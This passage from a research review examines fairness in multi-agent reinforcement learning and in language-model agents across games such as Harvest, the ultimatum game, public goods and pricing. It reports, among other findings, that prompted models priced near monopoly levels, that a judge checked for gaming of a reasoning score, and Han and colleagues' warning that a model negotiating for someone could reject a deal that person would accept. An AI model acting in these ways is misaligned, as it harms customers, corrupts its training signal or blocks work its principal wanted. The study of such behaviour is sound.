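| Same target | 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Varied targets | 45° | 764 | 0.95 | 6 | 0.38 |
| Varied targets | 60° | 861 | 0.91 | 319 | 0.64 |
| Varied targets | 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

When all agents aimed for 45° in Harvest, they earned almost exactly equal rewards, but little more than selfish agents did. This is partly because the angle depends only on the ratio between payoffs. One apple each and 100 apples each both give 45°, so an agent aiming for equal shares gets no extra social reward from making everyone better off.

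Agents that all aimed for 90° earned far more, but a few of them got most of the reward. Each agent aimed for the others to have the apples, so most of them worked for the group while a few specialised in eating.

Populations with varied targets around 75° did well on both measures, and McKee and colleagues conclude that diversity helps. The comparison does not establish this, because they trained no population in which every agent had a target of 75°. At 45°, where they trained both uniform and varied populations, the varied ones earned slightly more, but the difference was small compared with the variation between runs. Among the varied populations, spreading the targets more widely helped slightly in Harvest when the average target was high, but had no detectable benefit in Cleanup. Most of the gain may therefore come from strong but incomplete concern for others. McKee and colleagues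 also chose the weight w by testing populations with a 90° target, which could have favoured altruistic agents.

The targets changed individual behaviour as intended. In the populations the researchers examined more closely, agents with higher targets cleaned more waste and were more likely to leave the last apple in a patch. They also kept further apart, which spread the harvesting over more patches.

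### Combining altruism with fairness

If altruism alone produces unequal groups and fairness alone produces poor ones, an obvious remedy is to reward both. Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, did this with a function that economists use for goods that people want in balanced amounts. For two agents with positive payoffs, it is

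u = [s × own^ρ + (1 − s) × other^ρ]^(1/ρ)

The weight s is how much the agent cares about its own payoff, and a lower ρ reduces the utility of unequal splits. With s and ρ both at 0.5, a split of 9 and 1 has a utility of 4, an even split of the same 10 points has 5, and 10 points each has 10. The agent therefore prefers equal shares but also wants both sides to have more, which the 45° target does not capture. Wei and colleagues applied the function to the points each agent would collect in the rest of the game, whereas Hughes and colleagues had used recent points.

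Their main experiments had only two agents. They set s to 0.3, so each agent gave more weight to the other's payoff than to its own, and in Cleanup they made half of all cleaning attempts fail. The table converts their results to points per 1,000-step game.

| What the agents maximised | Points, Cleanup | Equality, Cleanup | Runs in which both cleaned | Points, Harvest | Equality, Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
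| Altruism and fairness combined | 310 | 0.77 | 9 of 10 | 720 | 0.96 |
| The average of both payoffs | 180 | 0.06 | 0 of 10 | 580 | 0.88 |
| Own payoff | 120 | 0.34 | 0 of 10 | 490 | 0.99 |
| Own payoff with inequity aversion | 140 | 0.60 | 2 of 10 | 430 | 0.93 |

In all ten runs with self-interested pairs, one agent cleaned the river and the other mostly ate apples. The collapse seen in groups of five is therefore not inevitable for self-interested agents. A cleaner with only one partner may still get enough apples to make the work worthwhile.

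In Harvest, the returns of the self-interested and the inequity-averse agents rose steeply, then fell as the agents learned to strip the orchard. The inequity-averse pair finished slightly below the self-interested pair. This seems to contradict Hughes and colleagues, but the equality scores suggest an explanation. Two agents that overharvest at the same speed have the same number of apples, so there is almost nothing to penalise. Inequity aversion can protect a shared resource only when overuse makes some agents richer than others. Wei and colleagues used a single random starting point for each method in Harvest, so the small difference between the two lowest scores could be chance.

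Agents with the combined preference rarely fined free-riders, so they might do much worse with a partner that does not share their preferences.

### When agents are unequal

All of these methods treat a difference in payoffs as evidence that an agent has behaved well or badly. That makes sense when agents are identical, but *Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın and colleagues, 2026) shows that it can be wrong when one agent earns less no matter what it does.

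Their example is a prisoner's dilemma in which one prisoner has a previous conviction and gets five extra years in every case. Cooperating means staying loyal to the other prisoner, and defecting means betraying them. Each prisoner's normalised payoffs range from 0 for their own worst result to 1 for their own best.

| Choices | Years for first-time offender | Years for repeat offender | Gap in years | Normalised payoffs (first-time, repeat) |
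|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 1 | 6 | 5 | 0.67, 0.67 |
| Only the repeat offender defects | 3 | 5 | 2 | 0, 1 |
| Only the first-time offender defects | 0 | 8 | 8 | 1, 0 |
| Both defect | 2 | 7 | 5 | 0.33, 0.33 |

The gap in years is smallest when the repeat offender defects and the first-time offender cooperates, so this is the fairest outcome under the Fehr–Schmidt function. The repeat offender is always worse off, so α is the only inequality weight that affects their utility. If the first-time offender cooperates, the repeat offender's utility is −6 − 5α from cooperating and −5 − 2α from defecting. Defecting is better by 1 + 3α, so the more the repeat offender dislikes inequality, the stronger their reason to defect. The advantage is the same if the first-time offender defects.

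The first-time offender is always ahead, so only β affects their choice. If β is above one third, they do better by cooperating, whatever the other prisoner does. Two inequity-averse prisoners can therefore end up with the first-time offender cooperating and serving three years while the repeat offender betrays them and serves five.

On the normalised scale, mutual cooperation gives both prisoners 0.67 and leaves no gap. A prisoner who betrays a cooperator gets 1 but is ahead by 1, which reduces their utility to 1 − β. If β is above one third, each prisoner now does better by cooperating when the other cooperates. Normalising removes the false incentive to defect but doesn't guarantee cooperation. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, since it also leaves no gap and a prisoner who cooperates alone gets 0 and falls behind.

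For learning agents, Demir and colleagues normalise the fading totals:

normalised total = (current total − lowest so far) / (highest so far − lowest so far)

The agents compare these normalised totals but still receive their own rewards in full. Suppose an apple is worth 0.5 points to one agent and 1.5 to another. If the first has a running total of 2 out of a maximum of 4, and the second has 6 out of 12, both have a normalised total of 0.5 and neither counts as ahead. Demir and colleagues also gave agents with more influence a heavier penalty, and let agents exchange estimates of everyone's totals when they could see each other.

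They tested these changes in Harvest with ten agents, half of which earned 0.5 points per apple and half 1.5. The beam removed an agent for 25 steps. Self-interested agents exhausted the apples. With ordinary inequity aversion, the low-reward agents received such large penalties for being behind that they stopped moving, and the high-reward agents collected the remaining apples. With a 45° target, the low-reward agents shot specifically at the high-reward ones, because removing them narrowed the gap. The modified versions of both methods eliminated this targeting and produced more sustainable harvesting.

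They also used a game called Coins, in which two agents collect coins of their own colour or the other's. In its standard form, an agent earns 1 point for any coin it collects, but the other agent loses 2 points if the coin was theirs. If both agents pick up every coin they find, half the coins belong to the other agent and the average gain is 1 − 2/2 = 0. Self-interested agents also averaged zero when one earned more per coin than the other. Ordinary inequity aversion helped somewhat, and agents with the modified version both learned to collect only their own coins.

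Demir and colleagues repeated each experiment ten times, so their results are better supported than Wei and colleagues' result in Harvest. But because they tested the three changes together, it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from normalising. The exchange of estimates may also matter. In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026), agents have to judge how others are doing without seeing those agents' rewards. When each agent saw only part of the map, cooperation collapsed if inequity aversion was part of the reward but survived if it entered through the learning update.

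Normalised fairness also accepts existing inequality. In the example with 2 and 6 points, one agent has three times as much as the other, but the split still counts as fair under the formula. In the Maastricht survey behind the priority-awareness model, people wanted to give more to someone poorer, which is nearly the opposite. Because the scale comes from an agent's own history, an agent that has never had more than a few apples will count that as its best possible result. A method that divided wages this way could treat someone who had always been underpaid as fully satisfied.

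### How far the results apply to people

Almost all of these runs involved only programs. Hughes and colleagues used a simulated dictator game to check whether their agents behaved a little like people. One agent could press a button to send its apples to another. Self-interested agents had no reason to press it, while agents with β pressed it even though this could only reduce their own payoff. In a related game, agents with α destroyed a richer agent's apples without gaining anything. These choices match the direction of human behaviour, but they follow fairly directly from the penalties, so they are weak evidence that people in a shared orchard would act like the agents.

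In *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game*, Hughes, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had groups of people play Cleanup. The groups succeeded when players could identify each other and track reputations, and failed when everyone was anonymous. Inequity aversion alone does not explain this difference, because a gap in apple counts is the same size whether or not players can identify each other. The failure of the anonymous groups also shows that people with ordinary social preferences can neglect the river, as self-interested programs do.

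The successful human groups took turns cleaning. The inequity-averse agents of 2018 instead had two regular cleaners, which a measure of equality based only on apples would not reflect. People might well object to the same two players always doing the work. Wei and colleagues measured how evenly agents shared the cleaning as well as the apples, which comes closer to capturing the human players' turn-taking, but they did not ask anyone whether the result was fair.

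People also learn these games very differently from agents. For *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups* (2021), researchers recruited 120 people to play Cleanup and trained each of their agents on 100 million steps of experience. A person who can read the rules and see that an empty orchard will stay empty may not need the penalties that help a program connect an action with its distant consequences.

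Caftory and colleagues train a reward model for Harvest on comparisons between whole games, using a formula for sustainability, equality or peace to decide which game was better. If people made those comparisons instead, their judgement could shape the training directly, and designers could learn whether people prefer equal shares of a depleted orchard to unequal shares of a full one.

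## How can an agent be given social preferences?

Researchers gave agents social preferences in the games Harvest and Cleanup by adding a penalty for unfairness to their rewards. Designers can also estimate people's preferences from their choices, or train a language model to follow a principle. They can instead leave the agents as they are and change the rule that divides the gains. These approaches require different knowledge and fail in different ways.

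### Writing fairness into the reward

A simple version comes from de Jong, Tuyls and Verbeeck (2008), in *Artificial agents learning human fairness*, who had agents learn how much of 100 points to demand. Each learning agent has a bell curve over possible demands, centred on its current best guess. Every round has four steps:

1. The agent tries two demands, the centre of its curve and a random draw from the curve.
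2. The game returns everyone's payoffs for each demand.
3. The Fehr–Schmidt function turns the payoffs into utilities. If anyone's utility is negative, that agent vetoes the split and everyone gets zero.
4. The centre moves towards the draw if the draw gave a higher utility, and away from it if the draw gave a lower one.

With σ for the width of the curve, the centre moves by

0.05 × [(utility of draw − utility of centre) / σ] × [(draw − centre) / σ]

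The curve also tends to narrow over time, so the agent experiments less as it settles on a demand.

Suppose a proposer in the ultimatum game has a β of 0.3 (its dislike of being ahead) and the responder has an α of 0.6 (its dislike of being behind). The proposer draws the amount it keeps from a distribution initially centred on 50 points, with a width of 5, and gets 55. Keeping 55 gives it a utility of 55 − 0.3 × 10 = 52, compared with 50 for an even split, so the centre moves up by 0.05 × (2/5) × (5/5) = 0.02. Over thousands of rounds, these small steps add up to a much higher demand.

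The learning rule relies on utility changing smoothly, but the proposer's utility drops abruptly when the responder refuses. The responder vetoes any split that leaves it with less than 27.3 points, so the proposer's utility rises steadily to about 59 at a demand of 72.7 and then drops to zero. If the curve's width is 0.1, its centre is 72.7 and the draw is 72.8, the rule moves the centre by 0.05 × (−59/0.1) × 1, or about −29.5, so a single refusal cuts the demand to about 43. Narrower curves cause even larger jumps, and de Jong and colleagues saw centres of around minus one million.

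The agent can also get stuck if the responder refuses both demands. Both then have a utility of zero, so the curve doesn't move and the agent will probably make unacceptable demands again in the next round.

De Jong and colleagues fixed the rule in two ways. They capped the difference in utility at σ, which reduces the jump in the example from 29.5 points to 0.05. They also ranked the lower demand as better when both demands fail, so the agent gradually asks for less.

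A single proposer facing a responder with a fixed threshold found the predicted split even without the repairs. The repairs mattered when several agents learned at once, as in the Nash bargaining game, where all players state their demands at the same time and get nothing if the demands total more than 100. With two players, the original rule failed in all 1,000 runs, while the repaired rule succeeded in all 1,000. The table shows average results with an α of 0.6.

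| Game | β | Veto | Average split | Least the worst-off agent accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ultimatum, two agents | 0.7 | No | 50.1 / 49.9 | – |
| Ultimatum, two agents | 0.3 | No | 100 / 0 | – |
| Ultimatum, two agents | 0.3 | Yes | 72.3 / 27.7 | 27.3 |
| Ultimatum, three agents | 0.3 | Yes | 41 / 41 / 18 | 15.8 |
| Nash bargaining, two agents | 0.3 | Yes | 48.2 / 48.2 | 27.3 |
| Nash bargaining, three agents | 0.3 | Yes | 33.2 / 33.1 / 33.3 | 15.8 |

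In the three-agent ultimatum game, the third agent gets what the first two leave. The first two raised their demands together until the third began to refuse, so neither of them could gain much at the other's expense. *Human-inspired computational fairness* (De Jong and Tuyls, 2010) shows a typical run of a later version, in which the first two pushed the third down to its minimum of 15.8.

The results show that the learner can find the splits the formula predicts, but they are weaker evidence that it learned to be fair as people are. De Jong and colleagues call the two-agent result a "human" way to play, but the agent offered 28%, while people offer about 40% on average. With a β of 0.3, it gave nothing unless the responder could refuse. The researchers chose α and β themselves, gave every agent the same values, and tested the agents only on each other.

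The rules of the game also contributed to fair splits. Three agents in the Nash bargaining game reached and kept a nearly even split in 93% of runs without any veto, because an agent that demanded too much usually left everyone with nothing.

### Replacing the formula with examples

A designer who doesn't know α and β can show agents a fair offer instead. In *Learning to Reach Agreement in a Continuous Ultimatum Game*, De Jong, Uyttendaele and Tuyls (2008) had up to 10,000 agents divide 10 points in pairs. Each agent used a single number both as its offer and as the least it would accept. Some agents served as examples and always used 4.5. The others learned from their own payoffs, starting either close to zero or around 4.5.

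The payoffs alone don't favor a fair number for these agents. If they all offer and accept 0.01, the proposer gets nearly everything, but each agent is the proposer half the time and so averages 5 points. They also average 5 if they all offer and accept 4.5. Agents without examples ended up at about 0.01 because the learning rule lowers demands more easily than it raises them.

Examples helped most when agents could change partners. A responder that received less than its minimum could cut its link to the proposer and connect to one of the proposer's other partners. The probability of doing so was a tenth of the shortfall, so a responder with a minimum of 4.5 that was offered 0.5 had a 40% chance of leaving.

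In a population of 200 with 30% examples, the average number was 2.64 when partners were fixed, and 57% of offers succeeded. When agents could change partners, the average was 4.45 and 87% of offers succeeded. Even 10% examples were then enough to bring the learners close to 4.5. But when agents could choose not to play, only about half of the games took place, because agents avoided the partners they needed to learn from.

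This method requires a number that the people involved consider fair, and 4.5 would be too high in some societies and too low in others. The agents also don't learn why 4.5 is fair, so they can't adjust it when one party has a stronger claim.

### Estimating preferences from choices

De Jong and Tuyls argue that inequity-averse agents can maximise their profit against people without being more generous than necessary, if the designer first estimates people's α and β. Experiments can provide starting values, which an agent can then update as it deals with someone.

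In the distribution that Fehr and Schmidt proposed in 1999, 30% of people have an α of 1 and 10% have an α of 4. Only these people would refuse an offer of $3 out of $10. If a self-interested agent makes that offer and the responder refuses, the agent therefore gives the two values probabilities of 75% and 25%. In the next deal, offering a third of the sum would earn the agent 67% × 0.75 = 50% of it on average. Offering 44% would earn it 56% for certain, so it raises its offer to $4.44.

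If the responder had accepted, the agent would have concluded that her α was 0 or 0.5, and its best next offer would have been $2.50. Her refusal therefore earns her an extra $1.94 in every later deal in which the agent still believes it reflects her preferences. Someone who cares only about money could turn down $3 once and recover the loss after two more deals, because the agent would mistake the bargaining tactic for a dislike of inequality.

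Even when people choose honestly, their choices in one setting may not predict their choices in another. Nunnari and Pozzi found that estimates of α are much higher in games where the other person's actions matter than in simple choices between divisions of money. So an agent that sets wages needs evidence from a setting similar to wage-setting.

An agent that uses the estimates only to predict refusals remains self-interested. The designer could instead have the agent adopt people's preferences as its own, but these may include some that the designer does not want. For example, an agent that copied the opening offers from the group bargaining experiment would offer less to anyone labelled AI.

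Researchers can also apply the method to an agent's own choices to check its preferences. Cook and colleagues did this with language models in 2026, as Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2025) describe in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*. The language models' choices in simple allocation games fitted economic models, but their preferences changed with the wording and were less stable in more complex tasks. One successful test is therefore weak evidence that an agent will behave the same way in use.

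### Instructing or training a language model

Designers can describe a social preference to a language model in words. *Where Are the Humans?* (Allmendinger, Deck and Müller, 2026) reviews 23 studies of systems with several language-model agents. In some of them, researchers told agents to be "agreeable" or to follow Kant's categorical imperative, which is roughly to act only on rules that everyone could follow. Such instructions can change behaviour substantially in short interactions, but Allmendinger and colleagues warn that the instructions do not ensure consistent behaviour in different situations.

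Training changes the model itself. In 2024, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi fine-tuned a small language model on the repeated prisoner's dilemma. *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?* (2026) gives their training signal as

reward = game payoff + weight × moral judgement of the action

The judgement can follow a rule, such as not betraying someone who cooperates, or reflect the total payoff. The size of the judgement has to suit the payoffs in the game. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, a player who betrays a cooperator gets 10 points instead of 5. With a weight of 0.5, the judgement would have to deduct more than 10 points to make betrayal unattractive in a single round.

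According to Allmendinger and colleagues, models trained with rule-based or utilitarian rewards earned higher payoffs in the repeated game than models trained to maximise their own payoff, which is possible because the game is a social dilemma. The trained behaviour also carried over to similar games. But *MoralReason* (2025) points out that the training was long and the test games resembled the training game, so it is hard to tell whether the model had learned a general principle.

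The 2026 work rewards the model's reasoning instead of its action. Another language model scores the reasoning from 0 to 4, based on how well it follows the moral rule, how good the argument is, whether it supports the chosen action, and whether it is an attempt to game the score. This could help a model apply a principle in unfamiliar situations, but only if the scoring model can recognise good reasoning. Nobody had checked its scores against human moral judgements.

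Lu and colleagues used examples instead of rewards. They chose a utility function, calculated the best action in the prisoner's dilemma and similar games, and fine-tuned GPT-4o on the resulting reasoning and choices. One version learned to maximise its own payoff. The other was based on *homo moralis*, a model that Alger and Weibull published in 2013. In its standard form, the utility is

(1 − κ) × own payoff + κ × own payoff if the other player acted the same way

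The weight κ measures how much the agent cares about doing what would work well if everyone did it. With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs used earlier, an agent facing a cooperator gets a utility of 5 from cooperating and 10 − 9κ from defecting, so it cooperates only if κ is above 0.56. Facing a defector, it gets 5κ from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so it cooperates if κ is above 0.2. An agent with a κ of 0.3 would therefore defect against cooperators and cooperate with defectors, which is nearly the opposite of reciprocity.

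This utility also gives an agent little reason to divide money evenly. If everyone follows the same strategy in the ultimatum game and is equally likely to propose or respond, each player averages half of the sum whatever the offer, as long as responders accept it. A designer who wants even splits would do better to train the agent on choices calculated from the Fehr–Schmidt function.

Lu and colleagues report that both trained versions behaved more consistently in the prisoner's dilemma, the trust game and the ultimatum game than the original model, which cooperated too readily and responded little to changes in payoffs. They then tested the agents on moral dilemmas about self-driving cars, where both versions favoured saving more lives. But the self-interested version became less willing to buy a car programmed to do so when family members would be riding in it, while the moral version's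 answer did not change.

The agents also set prices for two competing firms. The table compares their prices with the equilibrium price.

| Model | Price when the prompt encouraged collusion | Price when the prompt stressed competition |
|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-4o | Close to the monopoly price | Slightly above equilibrium |
| Self-interested version | Moderately above equilibrium | At equilibrium |
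| Moral version | Above equilibrium, but lowest of the three | Well below equilibrium |

The moral version's price changed least between prompts, which suggests that training can make behaviour less dependent on wording. But the *homo moralis* formula doesn't easily explain its low prices. A firm that sets its price as if its rival will charge the same should choose the monopoly price, because that maximises the two firms' joint profit. The model may have learned a broader idea of morality that includes customers. That is welcome here, but it means a designer can't rely on the formula to predict what the trained agent will do in a new setting.

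### Changing the allocation rule

An agent doesn't need social preferences if the rules make fair behaviour profitable. Economists call the design of such rules mechanism design. It is especially useful when anyone can bring an agent, because the designer can't choose the preferences of agents other people built.

Suppose Anna has $10 and puts $5 into a shared fund, while Ben has only $2 and puts in all of it. The fund grows by half, from $7 to $10.50, and a planner has to divide it.

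| How the planner divides the fund | Anna receives | Ben receives |
|---|---|---|
| Equally | $5.25 | $5.25 |
| By dollars contributed | $7.50 | $3.00 |
| By share of own money contributed | $3.50 | $7.00 |

With equal division, each extra dollar returns only 75 cents to the person who contributes it, so a self-interested person contributes nothing. If the planner rewards dollars contributed, each dollar returns $1.50, but Anna gets most of the fund because she started with more. Rewarding the share of their own money that people contribute helps Ben, but Anna could contribute all $10 and get back only $9, so she would rather keep her money.

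A planner therefore needs a way to choose between rules. It could maximise total payoff, the lowest payoff or the product of everyone's payoffs, but each choice favours different people. In 2022, Raphael Koster and colleagues trained a planner to win votes instead. Their participants played an online investment game in which some started with more money than others. The researchers trained neural networks to imitate the participants, then used these simulated players to find a rule that most people would prefer.

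New groups then played under both the learned rule and a rule designed by people, and a majority voted for the learned one. It partly made up for unequal starting amounts and returned little to free-riders. The planner learned how much weight to give to need and effort from people's votes, so nobody had to specify it. But a majority can also vote for a rule that treats a minority badly.

In a later study, Koster and colleagues trained a planner to manage a common pool and maximise the players' total payoff. The planner gave resources to players, who decided how much to return, and what they returned helped sustain the pool. It learned to give more when the pool was full and to give less to players who had returned little, but only temporarily, so they had a chance to cooperate again. This produced a larger surplus, shared more equally, than the rules the researchers compared it with. The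 researchers then wrote a similar rule that people could understand, and players preferred it to the trained planner.

This kind of planner needs control over the resource and an accurate model of how people will respond. De Jong and colleagues add that calculating the best allocation can be too difficult in a large system, especially if agents join and leave.

Agents can also enforce a rule among themselves without a central planner. De Jong and Tuyls tested this in a public goods game for two players with 10 points each. Every point contributed returns 0.75 points to each player, so holding back a point saves 0.25. A player who contributes less than the other risks a 3-point fine, with a 10% chance for each point of difference. Each point held back therefore adds 0.3 points to the expected fine, more than the 0.25 it saves, so even a self-interested agent does better by matching its partner.

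The probability of a fine has to depend on how much less an agent gives than its partner. If giving less always led to a fine, an agent that gave 2 points when its partner gave 8 would still be fined when it tried giving 3, and would learn not to give more. In the experiment, a third of the agents always contributed everything, a third started by contributing nothing and a third started by contributing about 7 points. The average contribution reached about 9 points, and rose further when agents could drop partners who gave less. This method does not need a planner, but some agents must be willing to pay to punish others.

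### Whose fairness?

The pricing experiment also shows why a designer has to specify whom the agent should treat fairly. Two firms that both charge the monopoly price share the profit equally, so an agent that compares only their profits would find nothing unfair, even though customers pay higher prices than they would under competition.

Few studies of language-model agents are precise about such questions. Of the 23 that Allmendinger and colleagues reviewed, 13 used an intuitive and poorly specified idea of fairness, and five based it on a moral theory. One system had an agent assess the ethics of engineering proposals without specifying what counted as ethical. Only four studies considered people and AI agents together. Allmendinger and colleagues call for researchers to state what they mean by fairness and who is supposed to benefit. Their search ended in early 2025, so the review leaves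 out most of the recent work on training.

| Approach | What the designer needs to know | What it has achieved | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put fairness in the reward | α and β, or an example of a fair offer | Stable agreements between learning agents, close to the formula or the examples | Refusals disrupt learning, and the chosen numbers may not suit the people involved |
| Estimate preferences | How the same people choose in similar deals | Values of α and β that agents can use to predict refusals | Values change with the task, and people can refuse offers tactically |
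| Instruct or train a language model | A principle clear enough to describe or score | Consistent differences between agents in games, pricing and moral dilemmas | Instructions may not hold in new situations, and trained agents may not follow the intended formula |
| Change the allocation rule | How people respond to different rules | A rule that won a majority vote, and a larger, more equal surplus from a common pool | The designer may not control the rules, and a majority may favour itself |

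## Do agents built on language models already behave fairly?

The learning agents in Harvest and Cleanup had no preferences beyond the rewards their designers wrote. A language model, by contrast, first learns to predict human text, which includes haggling, charity appeals, quarrels over inheritances and game theory textbooks. Its developer then usually trains it to give answers that people rate highly. Neither stage gives it the goal of maximising a material payoff, and the points it collects in an experiment are only numbers in its instructions. An agent built on such a model might therefore treat others fairly even if nobody designed it to.

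An agent might also look fair because it is agreeable. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, describe evidence that raters favour agreeable answers, which can lead models to go along with whatever the other party says. An agent that concedes early for this reason would seem generous, but it might concede to an unfair demand as readily as to a fair one. By contrast, Teo (2026), in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, argues that models reproduce textbook solutions in well-known games, which would make them play like self-interested agents.

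### Splitting money

Early results suggested that language models were generous. Teo lists a 2023 study by Brookins and DeBacker in which GPT-3.5 divided money more evenly than people do in the dictator game. GPT-3.5 also cooperated in 65% of single-round prisoner's dilemmas, compared with 37% for people. In 2024, Mei and colleagues compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with records of 88,595 people and found that the models showed more concern for others. These results don't fit Teo's theory, because the textbook dictator gives nothing. A 2024 study by Kitadai and colleagues fits it better, because models with stronger reasoning came closer to the theoretical solution of the ultimatum game than to human play. Teo took many of these findings from abstracts, and most of the studies relied on human results from earlier experiments, so the direction of the differences is more certain than their size.

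*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) compares ordinary models with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Li and Shirado ran each game 100 times with each model. Their public goods game doubled the contributions of four players and split the total equally, so a player got back half a point for each point they gave.

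| Model | Average gift in the dictator game | Cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma | Contributes to the public good |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50% | 95% | 96% |
| o1 (reasoning) | 42% | 16% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 47% | 96% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (reasoning) | 30% | 3% | 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 49% | 3% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 28% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41% | 100% | 99% |
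| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking (reasoning) | 32% | 96% | 93% |

The reasoning version gave less in every model family. Reasoning seems to bring the models' average closer to that of people, who give about 28% in the dictator game. DeepSeek-R1 gave close to 28% nearly every time, however, whereas people most often give nothing or half, so a designer who checked only the average would miss the difference.

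The models also accepted low offers in the ultimatum game. The smallest share they would accept averaged 10% for GPT-4o, 7% for o1 and 22% for DeepSeek-R1. British participants in the ChatGPT experiment by Dvorak and colleagues required about 41%. In the Fehr–Schmidt model, GPT-4o's threshold implies an α (dislike of being behind) of only about 0.13, while its even splits as dictator imply a β (dislike of being ahead) of at least 0.5. Agreeableness could explain this combination at least as well as a dislike of inequality.

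### Judging one's own share

Han, Hosseini and colleagues gave seven models the same questions that 150 people had answered (*Fair Like Us?*, 2026). In each question, four pirates divide ten items. In one, the participant values the whole treasure at $236, receives a trophy and a jacket worth $73, and has to say whether that share is acceptable.

A quarter of $236 is $59, so this share is proportional, meaning the person who gets it values it at an equal part of the total or more. A division is also envy-free if nobody would prefer another pirate's bundle to their own. Ten whole items often can't be divided that way, so researchers also use weaker standards. One allows envy as long as removing a single item from the other bundle would eliminate it.

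Models and people ranked these standards in the same order, but most models accepted envy-free shares more often than people did, and accepted shares that met only weaker standards less often. The table shows how often participants judged their share fair. When participants were offered a swap with another pirate, keeping the original bundle counted as judging it fair.

| Participant | Sees only their own bundle | Sees every bundle | Asked if the share is acceptable | Offered a swap |
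|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 80% | 86% | 73% | 31% |
| Phi-4-14B | 36% | 69% | 63% | 26% |
| DeepSeek-70B | 77% | 73% | 58% | 36% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 33% | 14% | 25% | 46% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34% | 19% | 28% | 26% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 33% | 19% | 30% | 26% |

The first two columns cover only proportional shares and two weaker standards. People reported being slightly more content when they were shown the other bundles, but the three most advanced models reported being less content, because they were now shown a bundle they would have preferred. GPT-5.6-Terra, the newest model, gave the same answer as its human counterpart 61% of the time, compared with 67% for the much smaller Phi-4-14B and about 50% for random guessing.

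Some questions also showed what each bundle was worth to the others. When a swap would have benefited both sides, people made it less than half the time and every model made it more than 80% of the time. A substantial fraction of people also made swaps that helped someone else but left them worse off, which most models never did. Some of those people may have misread the numbers, since people also missed many swaps that would have helped them. Even so, Phi-4-14B and two Gemini models made significantly more swaps that benefited only themselves.

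These models therefore seem stricter about their own share than the models that accepted a tenth of the money. This may be because a responder loses money by refusing an ultimatum offer but loses nothing by calling a bundle unacceptable. Even so, Han and colleagues warn that a model with the stricter standard, if it negotiates for someone, could reject an imperfect division that the person would have accepted, and so block a deal that would have left everyone better off.

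### Contributing to a common pool

Li and Shirado also tested whether reasoning makes a model less cooperative. GPT-4o contributed to the public good 96% of the time when it answered directly and 33% of the time when they made it work through 15 steps. Asking it to reconsider its first answer reduced cooperation by 58%. However, GPT-4o wrote the steps itself, and in one trial the last step included ensuring self-interest, so the procedure may have introduced some of the selfishness.

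The comparison between off-the-shelf models avoids that problem, but it doesn't show that reasoning always leads to free-riding. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cooperated almost as often with extended thinking as without it, and DeepSeek-V3 rarely cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma even without reasoning. A model's training seems to matter as well as how long it reasons.

Groups of four GPT-4o agents earned an average of 3,932 points over ten rounds, while groups of four o1 agents earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than its GPT-4o partners by free-riding on them, but every additional o1 agent reduced the group's total. When GPT-4o agents played with o1, they contributed less often as the rounds went on, much as people do when they see others free-riding.

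Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, added punishment and reward. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds. In each round, every agent received 20 tokens and chose between a group that allowed sanctions and one that did not. The researchers multiplied contributions by 1.6 and divided them equally within each group. Agents in the sanctioning group could then pay one token to take three tokens from another agent or give another agent one. Each agent would earn 52 tokens a round if everyone contributed everything and 40 if nobody contributed.

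| Players | Average contribution, out of 20 | Average earnings per round |
|---|---|---|
| People, in an earlier experiment | 18.3 | not reported |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning effort | 12.6 | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 43.7 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 43.5 |
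| o1-mini | 5.4 | 39.8 |

The reasoning models again gave less than the others. As its reasoning effort increased, o3-mini gave more but earned less, ending up with less than agents would get if nobody contributed. Punishment probably explains the lower earnings, because each punishment costs the group four tokens. People in the earlier experiment relied on punishment and used it more often than rewards, but GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.3-70B kept up their contributions while almost never punishing. Because each model played only with copies of itself, the experiment doesn't show whether rewards alone would work against a determined free-rider.

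More recent reasoning models do not free-ride on everyone. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) tested Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3 and GPT 5.2 and found that they cooperated about 91% of the time with generous partners and 18% of the time with extortionate ones. They also cooperated more with partners who had a good reputation. This resembles human reciprocity, although a purely self-interested agent may also cooperate with a partner who is likely to return the favour.

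### Taking from a common pool

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) describes a fishery game in which five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents choose their catches in private, see what the others took and discuss it. The remaining fish then double, up to the lake's limit. If the lake starts full, the agents can therefore take 10 tons each, or half the fish in total, every month without reducing the stock. If fewer than five tons are left, the fishery collapses.

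The researchers tested 15 models, all now old, on the fishery and two similar tasks. GPT-4o did best, sustaining the resource for a full year in 53% of runs. Claude 3 Opus did so in 47%, and most of the smaller models never did. Copies of Llama-3-70B exhausted the resource in the first month of every run, yet scored 91% for equality because they all took similar amounts.

The failures seem to have come partly from poor foresight. Survival improved significantly when agents were prompted to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did. Letting agents talk to each other reduced overuse by 21%, and most of what they said was negotiation.

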